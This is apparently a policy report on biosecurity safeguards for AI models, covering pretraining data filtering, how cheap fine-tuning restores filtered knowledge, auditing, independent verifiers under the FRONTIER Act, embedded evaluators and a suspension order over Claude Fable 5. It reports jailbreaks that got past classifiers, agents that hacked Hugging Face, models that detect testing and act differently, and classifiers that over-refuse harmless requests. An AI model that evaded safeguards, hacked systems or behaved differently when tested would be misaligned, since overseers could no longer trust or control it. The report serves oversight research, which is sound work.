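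The formats differ in whether the model can compare the answers. In the original test, anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%. Three other models each picked the right answer at least half the time without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, but some clues probably remained. In the second format, the model never sees the four answers side by side, and the researchers check which one it gives the highest probability. The filtered models' remaining score in the first format may therefore come partly from skill at guessing.

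The weak filter removed about as much hazardous knowledge as the strong one, and the model trained on its output scored slightly better on the general tests. This suggests that the second stage is worth having.

### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic. Their filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology.

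On 1,000 questions, guessing would get 250 right. The unfiltered model would get 337 right, 87 more than guessing, and the filtered model would get 308, 58 more than guessing. The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points either way, so the true reduction could be from about a quarter to two-fifths.

Both models also knew few of the answers. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, 337 correct answers mean that it knew about 116, and 308 mean that it knew about 77. The experiment therefore can't show how well a filter would work on a model that would otherwise know nearly all the answers.

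Chen and colleagues also compared six kinds of classifier for filtering, using sample documents. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model with special training scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over the whole collection, so they tried using it only to recheck documents the small one had flagged. The combination failed, and a model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

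Chen and colleagues suspect that their sample documents, written by a language model, were too unlike real web pages. A second check can work, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. But a standard that approved filters by their scores on sample documents would have approved Chen and colleagues' filter. A better test is to train a small model on the filtered data and check how well it answers questions about these weapons.

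### What a multiple-choice score can't show

WMDP-Bio uses multiple-choice questions with four options, but someone making a weapon has to plan the work, notice when a step has failed and find out why without a list of possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures factual knowledge, and that real danger may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

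A filter that halves the test score could reduce uplift by much more than half or by much less. The reduction would be larger if the filter removed the few facts that a novice could not have found elsewhere, and smaller if it removed facts that are easy to look up but left the general laboratory sense that helps a person fix a failed experiment. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found a similar gap between good written answers and practical success. Researchers could measure the effect directly by repeating that kind of trial with filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, which neither of these teams did.

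### How long the ignorance lasts

For open-weight models, the most important question is whether users can put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models given safeguards only after their initial training.

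Filtering also held up when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing new about hazardous biology, while the same training quickly disabled the safeguard used for comparison. This matters because companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents and could remove a weaker safeguard by accident.

Researchers disagree about how to describe the experiment's endpoint of 10,000 training steps. O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood that much training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, say that recovering the lost performance would take at most that much. UK AISI researchers worked on both papers.

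The difference matters less than it seems, because computing is cheap at this scale. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost less than $100, assuming that the 17 hours reported in *Deep Ignorance* covered all four runs. If each run took that long, it would cost about $170. Training the model took more than 15,000 processor-hours, so fine-tuning it takes well under 1% as much computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't very much, and that anyone able to do a little fine-tuning could probably do more.

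They expect finding good training material to be the harder part. WMDP's tests and collections of papers cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would take more expertise. This is a fair point, but the $200,000 also paid for writing the questions, and the biology papers were already published. Once someone assembles and shares a collection, others don't have to assemble it again. The argument is strongest for scarce or secret knowledge and weak for anything already in the open literature.

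The team also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on deliberately false documents about hazardous biology. This brought no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Evidence from biological models

Developers of specialised biological models have tried filtering the training data of models that scientists use. The open version of ESM3, trained without viral proteins, was noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly worse at others. Evo 2, the successor to Evo, was trained without the same group of viruses and did poorly at predicting how well viruses that infect humans survive and reproduce.

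Some of the researchers behind the Biosecurity Data Levels then fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, it got better at predicting sequences from other human viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This shows that some ability returned, but we can't tell what proportion because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

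Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with a family of protein models. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others on all but the viral ones. The models trained without viral proteins were worse than the others at predicting viral proteins but performed almost the same on other proteins.

The filter mattered more as the models grew. The largest models predicted how mutations affect proteins much better than the smallest. For viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%). For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

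Fine-tuning the models on the missing proteins restored the ability cheaply. By the researchers' cost assumptions, full recovery took about $1 of computing for a model with 150 million parameters, about $15 for one with 650 million, and between $47 and $79 for the largest. The cost might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but three sizes are too few to predict how it would grow.

The averages also hide large differences between viruses. For predictions about mutations, most of the loss came from the family that includes HIV, and there was almost no loss for the influenza family. Unfiltered models of this type are fairly weak on viruses in general, which limits how much ability a filter can remove.

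These experiments also suggest that excluding whole families of viruses is more likely to work than excluding single species. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2 learned to predict a virus it had never seen after a little fine-tuning on close relatives, so leaving out one species achieves little. But Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some families had little effect on a model's ability with the rest, so models don't easily generalise from one family to another. The Biosecurity Data Levels already define their restricted tiers by family.

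Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard and that governments may also need to control access to the models or the data. Two of them, including Maiwald, had already argued for data controls when they helped write the Biosecurity Data Levels proposal, but the group's result still supports that proposal.

### Whether larger models would work it out

The models in these experiments were small. The main model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 3 × 10²² operations to train, and California's law places its heaviest duties on developers of models that took more than 3,000 times that many.

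Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained text models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and looked for a trend across sizes. Models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead. They filtered whole documents and also individual tokens, which let them remove one sentence about a disease from a news article and keep the rest.

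With whole documents removed, the largest model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. With individual tokens removed, it did only as well as one trained with a seven-thousandth. Both gaps widened as the models grew. These results are encouraging and agree with those for proteins.

The trend could still reverse if more capable models learn enough from the few documents that a filter misses. Models that reason at length may also work out a missing fact from general science, much as OpenAI's recent models design proteins. None of the models in these experiments could reason in that way, so the results provide little evidence about this danger.

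The two papers on scale also report conflicting results on fine-tuning. As a share of their original training, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover on medical text but more to recover at predicting viral proteins. The difference may come from the kind of data or from how each team trained its models.

### Documents that the user supplies

A filtered model lacks dangerous facts but can still use them if they are supplied to it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, based on summaries of published papers. Filtered models answered well when they were given the summary. Most commercial assistants can now search the web and read uploaded files, so they can often find what the filter removed.

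O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little in such cases, because the user could have searched for the same document. The study of novices doing computer tasks gives this some support, since AI gave no advantage on the one long problem for which everyone had the source paper. But newer models may be better at adapting a published method to a user's situation.

O'Brien and colleagues combined their data filter with circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. The resulting model was much less able to use hazardous information in a document. None of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood every attack.

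A hosted model's ability to read supplied documents can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train one filtered model and keep a separate library of dual-use documents that the model can consult only for trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to train a second model on the removed material and could withdraw a laboratory's access immediately.

Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, which confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model's parameters during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it for approved users, such as vetted scientists, without a second full training run.

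### What science loses

The general tests in these experiments showed little damage, but they are too broad to show whether a virologist would notice a difference. A model could lose much of its knowledge of vaccines and still do well on tests of school biology, common sense and reading comprehension. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* included "inactivated vaccine" and "antimicrobial surfaces", so a filter that used only keywords would remove some papers about preventing disease.

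Chen and colleagues found that performance in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most when they filtered too aggressively. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology, the subject closest to the medical knowledge they removed.

The filtering method also affects how a model responds to harmless questions. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model whose training data was filtered by individual token refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals, but the one whose data was filtered by whole document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. If the same happened with weapons knowledge, filtering out whole documents could make a chatbot less useful to people who never ask about biology.

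### The missing chemical experiments

Chen and colleagues included chemical weapons in their filter but published one combined score for all weapon types, so its fall of a third could reflect a large effect on biology and none on chemistry, or the reverse. They also left fine-tuning to future work. *Deep Ignorance* and the protein studies dealt only with biology, so their results on durability may not hold for chemistry.

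Chemistry might well turn out differently. Papers on nerve agents and pesticides share many terms, so a keyword filter would probably flag a lot of harmless industrial research. A test of scientific facts would also barely measure a model's ability to help someone buy materials or produce chemical weapons in quantity.

Training one model for a chemical version of *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $60,000 if the model were the same size and each processor cost $4 an hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A government institute or the Frontier Model Forum could pay for several. The researchers should score chemistry separately and fine-tune the filtered models on harmless chemical papers to see how much of the removed knowledge returns.

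### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford say that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that mention filtering, but find that none explains precisely what and how much the company removed, how it did so, or how it judged the result.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. It said it had removed hazardous biosecurity material from their training data with filters built for GPT-4o, an older hosted model. Outsiders can tell from this that a filter existed, but not how well it worked. Chen and colleagues published far more detail about Anthropic's experiment, but they don't say whether Anthropic uses the same filter for the models it sells.

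Two developers could both truthfully say they had filtered their data for hazardous biology, even if one had removed far more than the other. The mildest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 0.9% of the main collection and the strongest removed 8.4%.

### What a filtering rule would achieve

For open-weight models, a filtering rule would mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to retrain a model. It would also prevent companies from removing the safeguard by accident. A small team that knew how to fine-tune and had the right documents could probably undo the filtering for very little money, so filtering would protect better where those documents are hard to find.

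That is still enough to justify the rule for capable open-weight models, since filtering costs little and few other safeguards last after release. But filtering alone shouldn't entitle a developer to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Before release, the developer should fine-tune the model on the removed material and measure how much of the lost ability returns. If a few hundred dollars of computing restores all of it, the regulator should judge the release as though the model had never been filtered.

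The case for filtering training data is weaker for hosted models, because their developers can already block dangerous answers, monitor accounts and control what the model finds by searching. Filtering would help mainly when those measures fail, for example if someone steals the weights or a developer runs some traffic without its classifiers, as Anthropic did with its contractors' chats. Legitimate scientists would lose the same knowledge as with an open-weight model, unless the developer restored it for vetted users. A standard could reasonably let developers of hosted models choose between filtering and other safeguards that do as well on the same tests.

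Developers sometimes publish the weights of a model that began as a hosted service. A developer that wants to keep this option has to filter the data before training.

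## Who can check a developer's claims

A developer may truthfully say that it filtered its training data and that its classifiers work, but outsiders can confirm little of this by using the finished model. If the model refuses a question about nerve agents, they can't tell whether the knowledge is missing from the model or only blocked. To find out, somebody has to examine the developer's systems and records. That could be the developer's own staff, an evaluator it hires, a government-licensed private body, or a government tester.

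### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor needs to test two versions of the model. The version without safeguards shows how much help an attacker could get after a jailbreak or a theft of the weights, and the deployed version shows what customers can get now. Testing the deployed version alone isn't enough because its classifiers can hide the model's failure to refuse harmful requests, as SecureBio found with an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

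To check a data filter, the auditor also needs the developer's records of what the filter removed and kept. The auditor has to confirm that these records describe the data actually used in training, since the developer could present a cleaner collection for inspection. If the developer stored a fingerprint of each document during training, the auditor can sample documents from the collection and compare their fingerprints with the stored ones.

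The auditor also needs incident logs that list successful jailbreaks, suspended accounts, classifier failures and any traffic that ran without classifiers. Anthropic ran its contractors' chats with its bioweapon filters off, and nobody could have discovered this by testing the public version of Claude. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. A company that compiles its log after an incident may leave out embarrassing details.

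These logs also contain customers' private conversations, and perhaps some dangerous answers. The auditor would therefore have to read them on the company's premises and take away only conclusions.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor checks the filter from the earlier invented example. The developer started with 1 billion documents, 100,000 of them hazardous, and claims to have removed 95% of the hazardous ones, which would leave about 5,000. The auditor draws 300,000 documents at random from the filtered collection, which still holds about a billion, and finds nothing hazardous.

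If 1 document in 100,000 were hazardous, the auditor would expect to find three in a sample of 300,000. The chance of finding none would be (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000, or about 5%. The clean sample therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 documents are hazardous. A billion documents could still include almost 10,000 hazardous ones. The auditor can conclude that the filter probably caught at least 90% of the hazardous documents, but can't confirm the developer's claim that it caught 95%.

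A larger sample helps, but the work grows in proportion. The last column assumes that a reader spends one minute on each document.

| Documents sampled, none hazardous | Most that could remain in a billion, at 95% confidence | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | About 10,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 3 million | About 1,000 | 50,000 hours |
| 30 million | About 100 | 500,000 hours |

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every hazardous document they see. If they recognised only 80%, as many as 12,500 hazardous documents could remain even if readers found none in a sample of 300,000. A classifier would read much faster, but it might miss the same documents as the developer's filter.

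Auditors would learn more from the same effort by sampling where hazardous documents are likely to be. If the collection included 20 million documents on chemistry, biology and medicine, and the auditor drew all 300,000 from those, a clean result would mean that fewer than about 200 hazardous documents remained among them. This sample would miss a production method posted on a hobby forum, so the auditor would also search the whole collection for the names of dangerous agents and precursors in several languages. Chemistry would need its own search terms, because a text about producing a poison may read like ordinary industrial engineering.

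Even a thorough search can't find kinds of documents the auditor hasn't thought of. Capability tests help because they measure what the model learned. If the version without safeguards can answer detailed questions about producing a nerve agent, either the filter missed something or the model worked it out from harmless science. The developer then needs other safeguards, regardless of what the sample showed.

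### Four kinds of checker

The table compares the candidates. For independent verification organisations (IVOs), it uses the terms of the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress.

| | Access | Expertise | Clearance for sensitive government information | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Almost everything | Know the model best, but few know weapons | Limited | The developer |
| Hired evaluators | Whatever the contract allows | Strong in testing AI, and in biology at SecureBio | Limited | The developer, donors, or both |
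| Accredited IVOs | A legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems | The government would check it before granting a licence | Possible, but slower to arrange than for officials | The developer |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Whatever developers agree to | AI testers, with weapons scientists elsewhere in government | Yes | Taxpayers |

Company staff can find problems fastest because they know where to look, but they depend on the company for their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, outside evaluators will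 learn less, because they rely on employees to tell them which records matter.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 covered whether the model could help plan laboratory work. SecureBio points out that access differs between companies, that the companies often decide what evaluators test, and that nothing obliges them to act on the results. A company could, for instance, ask evaluators to test its model's knowledge of virology but not of chemistry.

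Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but CAISI's annual budget is only $15 million. By comparison, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026), who writes for the think tank Third Way, considers CAISI's budget too small for systematic testing and wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million a year.

Sexton also thinks a government tester could more easily use classified information, which would especially help with chemical weapons because SecureBio's tests are about biology. But a government can use its power unfairly. In June 2026, officials restricted Claude Fable 5 after another company reported a jailbreak, but they did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton describes as similarly capable. Sexton worries that a developer's relationship with the White House could determine which models reach the public.

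The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to a government text published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. It has no announced role in checking developers. The government is contributing £100 million, OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in credits and technical support. The lab would be a poor choice to judge these two developers because they are providing up to two-thirds of its launch support. Its scientists could still help UK AISI design biology tests.

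### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard for such evaluators' work called AEF-1. It covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has described how its own work meets each part.

In its public reports, SecureBio states which versions of a model it received and whether they were enough to support its conclusions. It asks some companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the result. SecureBio chooses the methods and writes the report. The developer sees the report before publication so that it can identify confidential business information, but may not use redactions to hide a poor result. SecureBio says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

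SecureBio also tries to prevent developers from preparing their models for its tests. It keeps some tasks secret and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on tasks that others have seen. If a model scores 80% on the shared tasks and 55% on secret ones of the same difficulty, its training data probably included the shared tasks or very similar ones. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions.

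These rules make an evaluator's report easier to trust, but they don't require developers to cooperate. If a company refuses to provide the version without safeguards, SecureBio can only report the refusal. The rules cover access only to the model itself, so an evaluator who wanted to audit a data filter or read incident logs would have to negotiate for more access. Developers can also hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted AEF-1.

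### What the bills would set up

A law could give outsiders the access they now have to negotiate. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which included a system of IVOs. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that they later split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. They introduced that bill on 23 July. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November.

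The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new official in the Commerce Department license IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests, including how it would keep them up to date. The official could revoke the licence if the IVO seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The official could also revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

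Only the largest developers would need an IVO: those that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending would need only an annual audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, much like the one Illinois requires.

The IVO would examine whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models that the company used only internally. The process would work as follows:

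1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government the IVO's opinion and a summary of the main findings, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

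If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. The government can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether repeating an IVO's tests gives the same results.

The bill has three weaknesses as a check on weapons safeguards. First, it defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Read literally, this would let a very useful model pass with weaker weapons safeguards than a less useful one, although regulations could set a firmer minimum. Second, the bill penalises a developer for failing to answer the IVO's recommendations but leaves any requirement to carry them out to regulations. Third, as Sexton points out, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide before a model's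 release whether to block it.

OpenAI supports the requirement for independent assessment but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

A 2026 Virginia law told a legislative commission to study whether the state could license expert bodies to check AI systems against safety benchmarks. Developers could choose to submit their systems and would earn a seal of approval for those that passed. As a stronger incentive, SecureBio suggests protecting developers from some legal liability if they submit their systems to biological tests and fix the problems the tests reveal. This could encourage testing before release, but the protection would have to depend on the fixes working, or a developer could limit its liability by making ineffective ones.

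California's governor signed two related bills in September 2026. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to designate private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection from lawsuits for certified developers. AB 1405 began as a register that AI auditors would have to join, with a way for the public to report misconduct. A register would help California exclude dishonest auditors, but the state would still need to define a competent audit of weapons safeguards.

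### Why private verifiers might work

Supporters of IVOs mainly argue that private verifiers can adapt faster than a regulator. Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, says the FRONTIER Act would let competing verifiers improve their methods rather than fix one test in law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likewise praises the bill for leaving out detailed technical standards. This flexibility is an advantage for weapons tests, which can go out of date within months.

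Private verifiers could also ease the government's shortage of specialists. For example, an IVO could subcontract the chemical part of an assessment to industrial chemists and remain responsible for the result. Sexton adds that private verifiers could protect decisions about models from political interference, though under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still make the final decision.

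A supporter quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argued that the bill would spare smaller companies because its requirements depend on how much a company invests in AI. This would save those companies money, but a smaller developer with a dangerous model would also avoid the IVO assessment.

### The risk of lenient verifiers

Each developer would choose its IVO and pay for the work. Suppose the government licenses five IVOs and only one requires an expensive test of whether a model can help produce nerve agents in quantity. Developers could save money and trouble by hiring one of the other four. The strict IVO would lose business, so competition would make the checks worse.

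Accounting offers a precedent. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors, and ARI wants the government to supervise IVOs in a similar way.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing IVOs' funding sources. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent in practice. The bill also bans payment that depends on the result of the annual compliance audits, but it leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the regulator.

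ARI proposes stronger remedies, in addition to having the government assign a second verifier once the market matures:

- Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers.
- No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.
- Verifiers would rotate between developers, with limits on staff moving between the two.
- A marked difference between two verifiers' findings would prompt a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

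The revenue limit would be hard to apply in such a small market. If a verifier served five developers equally, each would provide 20% of its income, so it could not meet a 10% limit. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market. Assigning verifiers and paying them through a fund look more promising.

An experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat supports those two remedies. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. A pollution measurement is easier to repeat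 than a judgement about a model's danger, so the remedies might work less well for AI.

ARI also disagrees with the FRONTIER Act about lawsuits. The bill would protect a licensed IVO from being sued over a catastrophe unless it committed wilful misconduct. ARI accepts limited protection while the government is making the same checks, but says verifiers shouldn't have it once the public depends on their work. The bill's sponsors have a practical point, because no small non-profit could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and some capable evaluators might refuse the work without protection. Congress could perhaps limit the damages instead of removing almost all liability, so that a careless verifier would still have to pay something.

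The deeper disagreement is over who judges whether a developer's measures are adequate. The FRONTIER Act gives the first judgement to a verifier the developer selects, whereas ARI would always leave that decision to the government. ARI's approach seems safer for weapons because the best evidence may be classified, though private verifiers could still run many of the tests.

### What companies have agreed to so far

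While Congress considers the bill, outside checks in the United States remain largely voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* noted that the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore keep its promise with either a thorough review or a brief one.

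Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model may be dangerous while the company is still using it internally, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

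Apollo Research is mainly concerned with models that work against their developers. Its reasons for embedding evaluators in a company apply only partly to weapons knowledge, because an evaluator can learn a lot about public misuse by attacking the version the public will use. But only someone inside the company could check whether its classifiers covered every deployment, or whether it used its data filter. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims. A claim such as "no customer traffic runs without the biological classifier" would suit this method well.

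According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named two other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, whose involvement is the most relevant to biological weapons. It said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

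Accenture is a less obvious choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The non-profits in talks with Anthropic planned to use their own money, which would avoid that conflict of interest but make their work depend on donors.

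On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It gave them access to some of its researchers' internal resources for assessments focused on how models behave during training and internal use. The assessments could reveal weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but they won't show whether the public version of ChatGPT withholds weapons knowledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the access fell short of Altman's promise.

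Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets it publish findings but limits what it can include. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. The team may tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

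Companies and evaluators have argued over such terms elsewhere. Reuters reported that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, after both had endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that familiar evaluators controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports.

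Some redactions are legitimate in a report on weapons safeguards, but a company might also redact details to hide an embarrassing failure. A government institute could read the complete version and confirm publicly that the redactions didn't change the report's conclusions.

METR and Redwood Research have described how dependence on a developer affected their investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. A legal right of access would reduce that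 worry, but an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would still need the developer to hire it again.

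## What would make a standard hold across companies and countries

When a verifier reports that a developer's safeguards are too weak, somebody has to make the developer fix them. A government can fine the developer, stop it from releasing a model, refuse to buy from it, or let victims sue. These measures work best on developers with offices, customers and money in that government's country.

### What fines cost

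The EU, California and New York have all set fines for developers that break their AI laws.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who acts | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission | August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state attorney general | January 2027 |

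Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year. The EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion, but California could fine it only about $1 million for one violation. If a new model brought in a tenth of the developer's revenue, delaying it by a week would cost almost $100 million. A company that cared only about money would release the model and pay California's fine. Bad publicity or several violations might raise the cost, but the American fines look too small to change a decision about a major release.

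No developer appears to have paid a fine under any of these laws by November 2026. That is weak evidence about whether fines work, because the Commission has been able to impose them only since August and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet.

The Commission can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it, which a rich company would probably fear more than a fine. The United States has no AI law that gives federal officials this power, and in June 2026 they used export law instead.

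### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report, and on the evening of Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce.

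Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model anywhere in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

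In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a clear and fair process set out in law. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

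The government and Anthropic disagreed about who had been careless. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, The Straits Times reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

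Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

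Anthropic also tested other models on the reported exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, the government took a model away from all its users over an ability that other models also had.

### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before.

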